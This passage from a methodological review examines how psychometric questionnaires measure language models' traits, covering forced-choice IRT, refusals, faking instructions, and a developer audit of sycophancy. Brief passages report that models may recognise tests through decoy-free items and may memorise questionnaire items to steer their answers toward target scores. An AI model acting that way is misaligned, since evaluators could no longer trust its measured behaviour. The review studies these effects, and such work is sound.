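Shao and colleagues administered their questionnaires in Chinese and English. On average, the Chinese versions produced higher scores for respect for authority, loyalty, dominance and extraversion, and lower scores for fairness, agreeableness and emotional stability. The size of these shifts varied between language models, so comparisons of models within one language may depend on which language is used. GPT-5.4 changed least, and several others, including Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, changed considerably more.

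The language models remained recognisable despite these shifts. A classifier trained on English answers and tested on Chinese ones identified the right language model up to 78 percent of the time, and up to 73 percent in the other direction, compared with 11 percent for guessing. Each language model thus has a distinctive pattern of answers that partly survives translation, but this does not make deference scores from Chinese and English questionnaires comparable.

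The language of a prompt can change how a language model arrives at an answer. Won and colleagues found that Opus, with the same reasoning settings in both languages, reasoned before 562 of 720 answers to English dilemmas but only 150 of 717 answers to Korean ones. The English prompts were shorter, so language may not be the only cause.

### Refusals and questions that don't apply

Thurstonian IRT and MUPP have no response category for a respondent who thinks neither statement applies. In MUPP, a respondent who rejects both statements judges them again. If a language model would endorse a statement about parties and a statement about daydreams with probability 0.02 each, MUPP implies an average of about 26 rounds of judging before the model picks one. The resulting choice counts as much as a choice between two statements that clearly fit.

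Language models often decline to answer. Shao and colleagues got no valid answer to 13 percent of their questions, with rates ranging from 2 percent for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to 38 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2. The rate was higher in English (17 percent) than in Chinese (9 percent). These figures include refusals, statements that a question does not apply to an AI, and answers in the wrong format. They understate how often language models declined on the first attempt, because Shao and colleagues asked each question up to five times. If a language model declined a question 80 percent of the time, all five attempts would fail only 33 percent of the time.

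Valid answers are missing more often for some traits than for others. On one questionnaire, questions about extraversion had no valid answer 36 percent of the time, compared with less than 4 percent for questions about dominance or moral disengagement. A score based only on the remaining questions may describe a narrower trait, and that trait may differ between language models depending on which questions each one answered.

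Forcing a language model to answer can hide the problem without solving it. Through the API, Opus refused to answer 10 percent of the dilemmas that Won and colleagues posed, often because a single letter would distort a judgement that depended on circumstances. In a later comparison, an agent-style system prompt reduced its refusals from 85 out of 720 to zero, but also changed its choices. Researchers should therefore report refusals separately and check whether the ranking of models changes when they use only the pairs that every model answered.

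### Whether the items measure the same traits

Comparing respondents from two groups requires measurement invariance, which *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) defines as items measuring the same thing in both groups. The weakest form, configural invariance, requires only that the same items group together. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) points out that, for ordered answers, comparing average scores also requires equal thresholds.

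Language models' answers often fail to meet even the weakest requirement. In a study by Peereboom and colleagues that the same paper cites, language models' answers to human questionnaires grouped by the direction in which items were scored instead of by trait. This would happen if a language model tended to agree with everything, including both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier study of three language models in which this tendency reached 1.5 points on the rating scale. Forced choice has an advantage here because a respondent choosing between two statements cannot choose both.

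A broader problem appears in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* by Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026). They gave 50 language models 45 questionnaires on subjects such as personality, empathy and well-being, and summarised each questionnaire by the main dimension along which the answers differed. A single component explained 47 percent of the variation in these summaries, and the next explained 12 percent. On the first component, GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.3, at one end, and GPT-5.4 scored 1.4, near the middle, so even closely related language models could differ greatly.

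To find out what the component measures, Plisiecki and colleagues asked three psychology interns to rate 300 of the items. Items that described inner experiences tended to go with higher scores on the component, and socially desirable items with lower ones. The language models also disagreed less about some of these items when told to answer as a typical person. Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that the component partly reflects how readily a language model attributes experiences to itself. The ratings explained only 22 percent of the differences between items, so this explanation is incomplete. Summarising each questionnaire by one dimension also leaves out any finer structure that might match human traits better.

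Forced choice cancels such a tendency only if it affects the utilities of both statements equally. Suppose a language model's readiness to claim experiences, h, adds δᵢh to the utility of statement i and δₖh to that of statement k. The difference between the utilities then includes (δᵢ − δₖ)h. If "I feel other people's sadness" has δ = 0.8 and "I check my work for mistakes" has δ = 0.1, the pair has a loading of 0.7 on h, so a low empathy score may just mean that the model avoids claiming feelings. Questionnaire designers should therefore match statements on how much inner experience they describe, as well as on desirability.

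These failures do not always occur. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared people's answers to a Big Five questionnaire with those of language models imitating them. When Gemma-4-31B and gpt-oss-120b received only demographic information, the items in their answers grouped as they did for people. Under the same condition, the researchers had to remove one openness item for DeepSeek V4-Flash, and the items they removed for Qwen 3.5 Plus included four reverse-scored agreeableness items. The results changed when the language models received other information. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) finds more promise in measures designed for language models, such as choices in detailed scenarios, which have produced sensible correlations between traits.

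Passing a test of this kind supports using the items for that language model under that prompt. It does not show that the loadings or thresholds are the same as for people, and researchers need both to match before they can score language models with parameters estimated from people's answers.

### Checking a questionnaire before using its scores

The easiest check is to pair a statement with itself. Any preference between two identical options must come from their labels or positions. When Buchanan and Foster did this with portfolios, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4 31B almost always chose the same letter, while Llama 3.1 8B chose each letter about equally often. Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, similarly estimate position bias from prompts without any content. Position matters less when one option is clearly better, so these methods show how strong the bias can be but not how many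 answers it determines in a real questionnaire.

The researcher should present every real pair in both orders and in several paraphrases, and repeat each version several times. Won and colleagues recommend reporting the share of position-locked questions next to any measure of commitment, and comparing that share with the one expected by chance. The researcher can also use the same data to check whether language models differ from each other more than a single model differs from itself when the wording changes. If they don't, a ranking of the models mostly reflects the choice of wording.

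Another check is whether utilities can explain the choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing A over B plus the log-odds of choosing B over C equal the log-odds of choosing A over C. If a language model picks A over B and B over C 73 percent of the time each, it should pick A over C 88 percent of the time. A rate of 60 percent would be evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, even though the preferences would still rank A first, B second and C third.

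Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, turn this idea into a formal test. It covers any model in which the probability of choosing option i over option k is F(μᵢ − μₖ), including Case V of Thurstone's law and the Bradley–Terry model. The test finds the best-fitting utilities and measures how far the observed choice probabilities are from the predicted ones. If every pair of n options appears m times, the smallest departure the test can detect is proportional to 1/√(nm), so quadrupling the comparisons per pair halves it.

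Makur and Singh assume in their test that no choice probability is too close to 0 or 1, but many language models answer almost unanimously. The test also requires options to recur in overlapping pairs. In a questionnaire like the one Okada and colleagues used, each statement appears in only one pair, so some set of utilities will fit any choice probabilities perfectly and there is nothing to test. A researcher could add a few triangles of pairs, such as A with B, B with C and A with C. Position effects can also make a model's answers fail the test, so it makes sense to correct for them first.

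A good fit for each language model separately would still leave open whether a pair works in the same way for all of them. Psychologists test for this by letting an item's parameters differ between groups. In the binary Thurstonian model, this could take the form

P = Φ(c + dG + β₁θa − β₂θb),

where G is 1 for the language model under examination and 0 for the others. If d is clearly different from 0, that language model favours one of the statements more than its traits would predict. Letting the slopes differ as well would test whether the pair measures the traits equally strongly.

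No published study appears to have applied this test to language models' forced choices. The test needs many respondents per language model, so in practice each model would have to answer as many different personas. With 50 personas, as in the study by Okada and colleagues, the standard error of d would be at least about 0.18 for an evenly split pair, so the test would not detect shifts much smaller than 0.35. At a slope of 0.8, a shift of 0.35 affects the choice as much as a difference of 0.44 standard deviations in the trait. The test also needs some pairs that work the same way for everyone, because a shift shared by every pair would look like a difference in the trait.

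## A Thurstonian IRT study of nine language models

Two groups of researchers have given language models forced-choice versions of a Big Five questionnaire, because models' self-ratings on rating scales tend to be too favorable. One group scored the answers with rank points, and the other, Okada and colleagues, fitted a Thurstonian IRT model to them.

### Forced choice without a trait model

*Decoding LLM Personality Measurement* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models with 120 statements, 24 for each trait. On a seven-point Likert scale, each language model rated how similar each statement was to its nature as an AI. In the forced-choice version, it ranked the statements within blocks of three, each about a different trait. Li and colleagues grouped the 120 statements into blocks in five ways and presented every block in all six orders, so each language model produced 1,200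 rankings.

A positively keyed statement earned 1 point for first place, 0 for second and −1 for third, and a negatively keyed statement earned the reverse. In a block whose statements are all keyed the same way, these points add up to 0 whatever the ranking. Li and colleagues required the statements in a block to be within two points of each other on a ten-point scale of desirability, so few blocks can mix desirable and undesirable statements. If we reverse neuroticism, the scores are therefore probably close to ipsative.

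Both formats gave the language models high scores for conscientiousness and agreeableness, middling scores for openness and low scores for neuroticism and extraversion. The forced-choice scores separated the traits more. In most models, conscientiousness was well above agreeableness, although the two were almost equal in the ratings, and extraversion was much lower than in the ratings. Li and colleagues think the lower extraversion scores are more accurate, because language models have no social needs. But the total forced-choice score is nearly fixed, so a model that ranks statements about diligence and kindness first has to lose points on other traits.

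Li and colleagues also conclude that forced choice better captures differences between language models. Their results support this less clearly for differences between models than for differences between traits within a model. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings differed from those of the other models, but its forced-choice profile was similar.

The table shows their consistency index for each format.

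| Language model | Forced choice | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.93 | 0.70 |

We can't conclude from this that forced choice is more reliable, because the two columns measure different things. For each pair of statements in a block, the forced-choice index measures how often, over the six orders, the language model ranked them in its more usual way. It can't fall below 0.5, and random rankings would score about 0.66. The index for ratings compares a language model's average score on positively keyed statements with its average on negatively keyed ones after reversal. A model that answered 4 to everything would get a perfect 1. Llama's 0.33 corresponds to an average gap of 4.7 points out of a possible 6, so Llama must have given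 similar answers to statements with opposite meanings.

Li and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Claude and DeepSeek hardly changed, while Llama and GLM became less consistent above 0.7. The trait scores of GLM and both GPT models also changed noticeably above 0.7. They report that forced choice is less sensitive to temperature than ratings are, but they varied the temperature only for forced choice.

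Four of the models also answered the forced-choice questionnaire in six languages. GPT-4o's trait scores varied least between languages and GPT-3.5 Turbo's varied most. A model's scores in different languages were generally more alike than different models' scores in the same language, which fits the finding by Shao and colleagues that a model's pattern of answers partly survives translation. The consistency index ranged from 0.79 for GPT-3.5 Turbo in Arabic to 0.94 for GPT-4o in Russian. This index shows only how much the order of the statements mattered, so a high value in Russian doesn't mean that the Russian statements measure the same traits as the English ones. The translations came from an open-source project and had not gone through rigorous academic validation.

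### Measuring socially desirable responding

*When Perceptions of Social Desirability Differ* (Kleinbub and Seitz, 2026) describes socially desirable responding as a tendency to present oneself in an extremely positive way. People may do this to protect their self-image or to impress others. Psychologists call it faking when someone does it deliberately to reach a goal, such as getting a job.

It is hard to say whether a language model has a goal of this kind. Okada and colleagues avoid the question by measuring the effect of an instruction. Each respondent answers the questionnaire once after an instruction to be as honest as possible, and once after an instruction to make a really good impression. The measure of socially desirable responding is

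d = mean(θ_fake − θ_honest) / SD(θ_fake − θ_honest),

where both θs are estimated traits and SD is the standard deviation over respondents. Okada and colleagues reverse the sign for neuroticism, so a positive d always means a shift in the desirable direction. They treat a shift of up to 0.2 as negligible and advise against using a questionnaire whose shift exceeds 0.5.

Because the formula divides by the spread of the shifts, d depends on how uniform they are as well as how large. If scores rise by 0.3 on average, d is 3 when the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 0.3 when it is 1. Okada and colleagues found that the shifts in language models' ratings were comparable to those in studies of people instructed to fake, but language models may follow the instruction more uniformly than people do, which would raise their d. They also caution that the human figures combine many questionnaires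 and scoring methods.

### Choosing 30 matched pairs

If two statements sound equally good, a respondent who wants to make a good impression has no obvious reason to prefer either one. Okada and colleagues therefore needed a desirability score for each statement. They asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate how desirable each of 100 public-domain statements about the Big Five would be in an adult, from 1 to 9. Each model rated every statement 30 times, in a new random order each time, and a statement's score is the average of all 60 ratings. The two models' average ratings correlated at 0.993.

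To check the ratings against human opinion, Okada and colleagues had the same two models rate 100 adjectives from a database of human desirability norms. Each model's ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.95.

After dropping two statements about voting, Okada and colleagues used an optimization program to choose 30 pairs. The program first made the largest difference in desirability within any pair as small as possible. Keeping that maximum fixed, it then minimised the sum of the squared differences. The solution also had to meet several conditions:

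- The two statements in a pair measure different traits, and no statement appears twice.
- Each trait appears in 12 pairs, and each combination of two traits appears in three.
- Between 40 and 60 percent of the pairs combine a positively keyed statement with a negatively keyed one.
- Within each trait, at least 30 percent of the statements are positively keyed and at least 30 percent are negatively keyed.

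In the final questionnaire, the two statements in a pair differ in desirability by an average of 0.03 points. One pair is "Respect others" (agreeableness) against "Remain calm under pressure" (neuroticism, negatively keyed), and both statements have a desirability of 9.00.

This pair counts towards the required share of mixed pairs only because neuroticism is named for its undesirable end. If we called the trait emotional stability, both statements would be positively keyed. The questionnaire has 12 mixed pairs, the minimum allowed, and all of them involve neuroticism. Renaming a trait can't change how much information a pair provides, so the requirement did not bring the usual benefit of mixed keying.

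The matching may also be less precise than a difference of 0.03 suggests. A correlation of 0.95 leaves a typical error of about 0.31 standard deviations, and the chosen statements' desirability scores have a standard deviation of about 2.9. If the models rate statements as well as they rate adjectives, their scores typically differ from the human norm by about 0.9 points, which is five times the largest difference within any pair.

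For a study of language models, what the models themselves find desirable arguably matters more. Both raters were among the nine models tested, but none of the three Claude models that took the questionnaire rated the statements. People differ in such judgements. Kleinbub and Seitz cite a study in which students pretended to apply for a psychology degree; psychology students made themselves look less neurotic, and students of other subjects made themselves look more so. *Spotting the “Ideal” Personality Response* reports that there was slight agreement about the ideal answer even for the most closely matched blocks, and that a statement's desirability depended on the job. A pair balanced for an adult in general may therefore be unbalanced for an AI assistant.

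### Personas and the pooled fit

In December 2025, Okada and colleagues queried three versions each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Each model played the same 50 personas. The researchers drew each persona's intended trait levels at random and described them in five sentences, one for each trait, in a form such as "You are very …". They then instructed the model to answer as that person would.

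Each of the nine models answered as each of the 50 personas under both instructions, which gives 900 respondents. Each respondent rated the 60 statements on a seven-point scale and graded the 30 pairs made from them.

Okada and colleagues fitted one graded response model to all the ratings and one Thurstonian model for graded preferences to all the pairs. Because each fit covers all nine language models and both instructions, every statement has one discrimination and every pair has one set of thresholds. This puts the honest and fake-good scores on the same scale, so the difference between them is meaningful. It also assumes that the statements work the same way for all nine language models.

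The researchers estimated both models in Stan, with a prior distribution for each parameter. The traits have independent standard normal priors. This fixes the scale, so a score of 0 is roughly the average for this study's mixture of honest and fake-good personas. The thresholds have normal priors with a standard deviation of 1.5. The prior for the size of each discrimination is the positive half of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, which puts 95 percent of its probability below 0.98. That is fairly cautious for language models whose prompts have just described their traits with the word "very", but 900 sets of answers can outweigh it.

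The personas' intended trait levels play no part in the fit. The software receives only the answers, the trait that each statement measures and the statement's keying. To check the scores, Okada and colleagues then correlated the estimated traits with the intended ones, using the answers given under the honest instruction.

### Smaller shifts and somewhat weaker recovery

Nine language models and five traits give 45 shifts between honest and fake-good scores. On the rating scale, all 45 were statistically significant and in the desirable direction. With graded pairs, only 4 were significant. The models with the largest rating-scale shifts improved the most, although some models still had shifts that were not negligible.

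A real shift can be too small to reach significance. With 50 personas, d has to be at least about 0.28 to be significant at the 5 percent level, which is above the limit of 0.2 that Okada and colleagues set for a negligible shift. Noisier scores also lower d. If every persona's true score rises by 0.5, d is about 1.2 when the error in each estimated score has a standard deviation of 0.3, and about 0.6 when the standard deviation is 0.6. The questionnaire of pairs collects half as many answers, so noise probably accounts for part of the difference between the formats. It is unlikely to explain why shifts that were large in the ratings were close to zero in the pairs.

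Because a format could produce small shifts by measuring nothing, Okada and colleagues also checked how well the scores recovered the personas. The correlation between intended and estimated traits was often somewhat higher for ratings than for graded pairs, but with pairs it still stayed at 0.50 or above for most models, which they consider acceptable. The pairs therefore retain information about the personas.

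### A shift that pairs can hardly detect

The design of this questionnaire is another reason to expect small shifts. Once neuroticism is reversed, both items in every pair are keyed in the same direction, so the answers carry little information about the average of a respondent's traits. An instruction to make a good impression mainly changes that average, because it pushes all five traits in the desirable direction.

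Suppose the instruction has the same effect on the answers as raising every trait by 1. On a rating scale, a statement with a discrimination of 0.8 then becomes 0.8 more attractive. In a pair with discriminations of 0.8 and 0.6, the two increases mostly cancel, and the scaled difference between the utilities changes by only 0.2/√2 = 0.14.

This cancellation makes forced choice resistant to faking, but it also removes real differences. A persona that is kind, diligent, sociable, calm and curious could give much the same answers as one that is none of these things. Personas like these are fairly common in the study because all ten correlations between the intended traits are positive when neuroticism is reversed, and they average 0.31.

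We can estimate how much this lowers recovery using the earlier formula for questionnaires that measure only differences between traits. With five traits and an average correlation of 0.31, the highest possible reliability is about 0.55, so the estimated traits could correlate with the intended ones at no more than about 0.74. Unequal discriminations would raise this limit a little. A questionnaire could therefore reach the recovery that Okada and colleagues consider acceptable, and even the 0.70 they call strong, without measuring a persona's overall level at all. Human questionnaires have the same problem. In simulations for *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?*, Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020) found that Thurstonian scores from equally keyed statements stay partly ipsative even with 30 traits.

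The existing data would allow a direct test. A researcher could average each persona's five estimated traits, with neuroticism reversed, do the same for the intended traits, and correlate the two averages across personas. A high correlation would mean the questionnaire resists faking and still measures the overall level. A correlation near zero would mean the small shifts come mostly from a dimension the questionnaire can't measure.

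### Limits of the comparison

Okada and colleagues used the same 60 statements in both formats, which gives 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons. This may put the pairs at a disadvantage in the recovery results. Suppose the pairs recover a trait with a correlation of 0.60, or a reliability of 0.36. By the Spearman–Brown formula, doubling the number of pairs would raise the reliability to 0.53 and the correlation to 0.73. The gain would be smaller if the extra pairs were also uniformly keyed. Okada and colleagues recommend comparing the formats again with equal numbers of answers.

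The prior on the traits doesn't match the personas either. It treats the traits as independent, which implies a variance of 0.20 for a persona's average over the five traits, whereas the intended correlations imply 0.45. The prior pulls the personas' averages together more strongly than it should, and this matters more for the pairs than for the ratings because the pairs contain less information to counteract it. Estimating the correlations from the data, as Brown and Maydeu-Olivares do, would correct the mismatch but wouldn't add the information that the pairs lack.

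The 900 respondents are also not independent, since each persona appears 18 times. If 70 percent of the variation in answers lies between personas, the earlier formula for clustered data gives an effective sample size of about 70. The estimates of the discriminations and thresholds are therefore less certain than the fit implies. This affects the comparison of honest and fake-good answers less, because it pairs each persona with itself. But all nine models played the same 50 personas, so an unusual set of personas would affect every model's results. Okada and colleagues suggest a hierarchical model to account for the repeated personas and the effects of the instructions.

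The use of personas is the most important limit for comparing language models. A model that reads "You are very …" and answers accordingly shows that it can connect a description with related statements, and it may do this partly from memory. Han, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, found that language models had memorised the items of some well-known questionnaires and could adjust their answers to reach target scores. Okada and colleagues built new pairs, but they used public statements.

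Good recovery of personas therefore doesn't show that the questionnaire measures anything stable in a language model that answers as itself. Studies without personas have reached different conclusions about this. Shao and colleagues found that the answers contain stable information about which model gave them. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave personality and risk-preference tests to 56 language models and concluded that the answers reflect response bias rather than traits. A test's apparent reliability depended almost entirely on the share of its items for which the trait and the bias point in opposite directions. The two findings are compatible, because a response bias can itself be stable and differ between models.

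Matched pairs could help separate traits from bias in models' ordinary answers, but Okada and colleagues did not test this. They compared how much the models' answers shifted and how well the models played their personas, but did not rank the models themselves on agreeableness or any other trait. A study that ranked them this way would have no intended trait levels to check its scores against.

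## A developer audit that fits neither model

Bosnjakovic ranks language models, which answer without a persona, to find out whether a developer's models share lasting tendencies, such as deferring to users or treating unequal evidence as balanced. In the first version of the paper, from February 2026, Bosnjakovic cited Thurstonian IRT and MUPP to justify estimating models' relative positions without ground truth. In the revised version, Bosnjakovic acknowledges fitting neither model and calls the analysis descriptive and rank-based.

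Neither model needs an answer key, as the original appeal correctly said. But a statistical model can justify only the scores computed with it. Both models are also mainly for choices between statements about different traits, and the audit contains no such choices.

### One scored blank among decoys

Each item is a short scenario with several blanks, only one of which is scored. A rubric assigns each of that blank's five options in advance to a level from 1 to 5 on a dimension such as sycophancy. The other blanks are decoys on unrelated subjects, meant to hide what the item measures from the tested model. A program shuffles the options reproducibly, and every model answers at temperature 0. For the revised version, language models wrote the items and independent judges filtered them.

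Shuffling stops a position habit from favouring any one level, but the habit still affects the scores. A language model that guesses, or always picks the first option, will average about 3. Suppose level 1 is the best answer and a model always picks it when it isn't guessing. It scores 1.2 if it guesses on 10 percent of the items and 1.8 if it guesses on 40 percent. The model looks more sycophantic in the second case, though only its rate of guessing has changed.

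### The first analysis

The first version covered nine language models. Bosnjakovic used mixed linear models, which separate the variation in answers between developers from the rest of the variation. On six dimensions, the developer accounted for about 0.5 to 4 percent of the variance, and the wording of the items mattered much more.

A small share of the variance in single answers can become a much larger share in averages. If the developer accounts for 1 percent and the rest varies independently from answer to answer, the developer accounts for about half of the variance in averages of 100 answers. However, the rest is not all independent. Two models from one developer can differ consistently across items, and adding items does not average that difference away.

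Bosnjakovic also reversed the scoring of the false-balance dimension as a check. GPT-5's average was about 1.25 on the original scale, so it should have become about 4.75, and it was 4.65. The order of the developers also reversed, as expected. This is weak evidence that the scale is sound, because the tested models never see the levels, so reversing them mostly relabels the same answers. If the rubric had put two options in the wrong order, they would still be in the wrong order.

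### What changed in the revision

The revised audit covers 18 models from six developers on 18 dimensions. Bosnjakovic now counts a difference only if it is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests and is at least 0.2 standard deviations. Several earlier claims no longer hold as originally stated.

| First version | Revised version |
|---|---|
| The method estimates latent traits | The method describes and ranks answers |
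| Developers' signatures outlast individual model versions | Models from one developer differ about as much as developers do |
| Developers differ in socio-economic leanings as well as in sycophancy | Developers keep a consistent order only on dimensions with a defined failure |
| Decoys hide the purpose of the test and make differences harder to detect | A controlled test detects no effect of decoys |
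| Biases compound when one developer's models judge each other | Whether they compound is a question that motivates the study |

The claim about decoys had been based on the finding that removing them raised the number of significant differences between models from 8 to 18. Without decoys, Gemma 3 27B's scores improved, Gemini 2.0 Flash's got worse and GPT-5's stayed the same. Bosnjakovic interpreted these changes as signs that some models recognise a test, but chance could also produce these mixed results.

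The revision also gives reason to doubt that a developer's signature is lasting. Across four transitions between major versions, the later models scored lower on failures such as sycophancy in 26 of 30 comparisons. A developer could keep its rank while its models improve, but its absolute scores would change.

### How much the developer ranking shows

The main result concerns 14 dimensions on which one end of the scale is a defined failure, such as sycophancy, false balance or overconfidence. Bosnjakovic ranked the developers on each dimension and found that agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.527, where 1 means identical rankings. Anthropic came first or second on 13 of the 14 dimensions. Meta came fifth on ten, although one small model accounted for much of its position. On dimensions about the direction of a model's values, W was 0.289 and not significant.

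These two figures are not directly comparable, because random rankings give an average W of 1/m for m dimensions. We can instead convert W into the average rank correlation between two dimensions,

r = (mW − 1)/(m − 1).

The reported p-values (0.000006 and 0.48) are consistent with tests that rank five developers, on 14 failure dimensions in the first test and three value-laden dimensions (m = 3) in the second. The value of r is 0.49 for the failure dimensions and −0.07, or roughly no agreement, for the value-laden ones.

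Three dimensions are too few to conclude much from this. Even if they had agreed as well as the other 14 do, W would have been about 0.66 and the p-value about 0.09, which is not significant. Agreement also depends on which end of each scale gets the 5. Developers could differ sharply on both economic inequality and another political question, but rank in different orders because the two scales point in unrelated directions. Bosnjakovic's conclusion that developers don't differ reliably in ideological lean is therefore too strong.

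The result for the failure dimensions is statistically much clearer, but it doesn't isolate the developer's influence. Suppose developers had no influence and language models differed in some general quality, so that their scores on any two dimensions correlated at about 0.5. If we sorted the models at random into equal groups and averaged their scores, the group averages would also correlate at about 0.5, because averaging shrinks the variation in general quality and all other variation in the same proportion. W would again be around 0.5.

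That general quality could be how often a model guesses. A model that often guesses moves towards 3 on every dimension, which looks like a failure where 1 is the best answer but is only the middle on a value-laden dimension. Guessing could therefore produce agreement on the failure dimensions and none on the others. Meta's models may guess often, since position swayed Llama 3.1 70B more often than any other model tested when Buchanan and Foster offered equally valuable portfolios. But Anthropic's high rank could equally reflect training against these failures.

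A simple check is to shuffle the developer labels among the 18 models, keeping each model's scores together, and recompute W many times. If random groupings often reach 0.527, the result shows consistent differences between models but not between developers.

### Choosing among five options on one trait

All five options in an item concern the same trait, so a model's choice among them directly shows its level on that trait. This avoids the problem of uniformly keyed pairs. Either the graded response model or an ideal-point model of choice would suit the data.

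The ideal-point version, which *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models* describes, gives each option its own position on the trait. If option k has position ψₖ, we can write its utility as

uₖ = −½a(θ − ψₖ)² + cₖ + noise,

where a > 0 is the item's discrimination and cₖ is any extra appeal, for example from better writing. As with two statements about the same trait, the squared terms in θ cancel when we compare options. With the noise that logistic choice models use, the probability of picking option k is

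P(k) = exp(sₖθ + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼθ + bⱼ),

where sₖ = aψₖ and bₖ = cₖ − ½aψₖ². This is Bock's nominal model, so its slopes sₖ give the options' positions on the trait, apart from the choice of zero and unit.

Segado, Adair and colleagues (2025), in *A multidimensional Bayesian IRT method for discovering misconceptions from concept test data*, apply a nominal model with several traits to about 10,000 students' answers to a physics test. They explain that an option whose slope lies between those of two others is most likely to be chosen at intermediate values of θ. The nominal model could therefore account for moderate language models choosing a middle option in the audit, without a separate ideal-point curve. If the slopes are equally spaced, the nominal model becomes the partial credit model, as *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models* (2020) notes. The partial credit model treats the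 rubric's levels as evenly spaced positions, but still lets some options be more popular than others.

Situational judgement tests, which ask people how they would respond to a described situation, are the closest human equivalent of the audit. Guo, Zu and colleagues compared ways of scoring one in *Evaluation of Different Scoring Rules for a Noncognitive Test in Development*. When IRT models fitted the data, they made the scores much more reliable, especially the nominal model. For the audit, the nominal model is most useful for checking the rubric's order. If that order holds, the simpler graded response model is better for the final scores, because there are only 18 language models.

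### A model with developers in it

The graded version needs only two additions to represent the structure of the audit. For one dimension,

P(Y ≥ k) = logistic(aθ + w − κₖ₋₁), with θ = D + M.

Here D is the developer's position, M is how far a model departs from it, and w is an effect specific to that model and one item. Each item has its own discrimination a and four thresholds κ. D, M and w have normal distributions with mean 0, and setting the combined variance of D and M to 1 fixes the unit of θ. The variance of D is then the developer's share of the differences between models. It would be about one half if models vary as much within developers as between them, as the revision suggests.

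The thresholds help in interpreting a gap between two averages. For an item with a = 1, w = 0 and thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, raising θ from 0 to 1 raises the expected answer from 3.00 to 3.74, but raising it from −4 to −3 only raises it from 1.12 to 1.30. GPT-5, with an average of 1.25 on false balance, would be in that lower range if the audit's items were like this one. A difference of a few hundredths there could reflect a real difference in the trait or just a handful of answers, and the models' ranks can't be used to distinguish the two. Bosnjakovic could also use the thresholds to identify which items can separate the models at that end.

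The split between D and M matters most for claims about developers. Suppose we know the exact positions of a developer's three models, which are 0.2, 0.3 and, for a small model, 2.0. If D and M each have a variance of 0.5, the best estimate of the developer's position is 0.63, with a 95 percent interval from −0.07 to 1.32. Without the small model, the estimate would be 0.17. More items would not narrow the interval, because the uncertainty comes from having only three models. We need the interval to make claims about what the developer's training tends to produce, but not to describe how these three models behave.

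This approach is already available for AI evaluations. In *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend multilevel models for nested data and name developers as one possible source of variation. They warn that analyses that ignore the nesting tend to overestimate effects. A later comparison, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, found that such analyses can also produce spurious differences between models. The audit would need little new software, since *Bayesian Item Response Modeling in R with brms and Stan* (Bürkner, 2019) shows how to fit graded response and partial credit models with multilevel formulas.

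The existing data could support only part of the model, because with one answer per item, w can't be distinguished from random noise. The design in Kriegmair's *Machine individuality* (2026) can separate the two, because ten open-weight models rated the same words and gave each rating five times. At temperature 0, repeating an identical prompt would add almost no information, so an audit should vary the option order and wording instead. Including w would then keep five versions of a scenario from counting as five independent items. An effect for each option's place in the list would help separate position bias from the trait.

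The small number of developers is harder to fix. Even if we knew the positions of six developers exactly, a 95 percent interval for the standard deviation of D would run from about 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate. A researcher could fit all 14 failure dimensions together and estimate the correlations among the Ds separately from those among the Ms. In principle this would show whether the consistent ranking comes from developers or from individual models, but six developers would give only a rough answer.

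### Testing the order of the options

A researcher can test the rubric by fitting the nominal and graded models to the same answers and comparing them. Arias, Ponce and colleagues (2020), in *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, show that this comparison can detect a false order that other statistics miss. They asked 548 people to rate how well seven adjectives described them, from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". One set contained real words for extraversion, such as "talkative", and another contained invented words, such as "cethonit".

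The ratings of the invented words looked like those from an excellent questionnaire, with an internal consistency of 0.89 and an almost perfect fit to a single factor. But the nominal model fitted them far better than the graded one, with a BIC of 7,645 against 8,749 (the BIC measures misfit with a penalty for extra parameters, so lower is better). For the real words, the graded model fitted better, at 10,063 against 10,248. The ratings of the invented words were best explained by three groups of people with different habits, such as always choosing the lowest category. Consistent answers in the audit would likewise not show that its levels form a scale.

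The audit has far fewer respondents. If a dimension had 50 items, 18 models would give 900 answers, while the nominal model would have 400 item parameters and the graded model 250. Segado and colleagues make the nominal model usable with small samples by using hierarchical priors, which pull uncertain estimates towards those of similar parameters. These priors suit the audit because, under its rubric, level 4 should mean much the same in every item. A researcher could estimate one common set of five slopes for each dimension, let individual items depart from it slightly, and check whether the common slopes rise from level 1 to level 5.

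The check should use these slopes rather than the points at which neighbouring options become equally likely. Suppose three options have slopes of 0, 1 and 2 and intercepts of 0, −1 and 0. The first two options are equally likely at θ = 1 and the last two at θ = −1, so the crossing points are in reverse order even though the slopes are correctly ordered. This happens only because the middle option is unpopular, perhaps due to awkward wording. Tutz (2019), in *On the Structure of Ordered Latent Trait Models*, likewise argues that the partial credit model does not require ordered thresholds.

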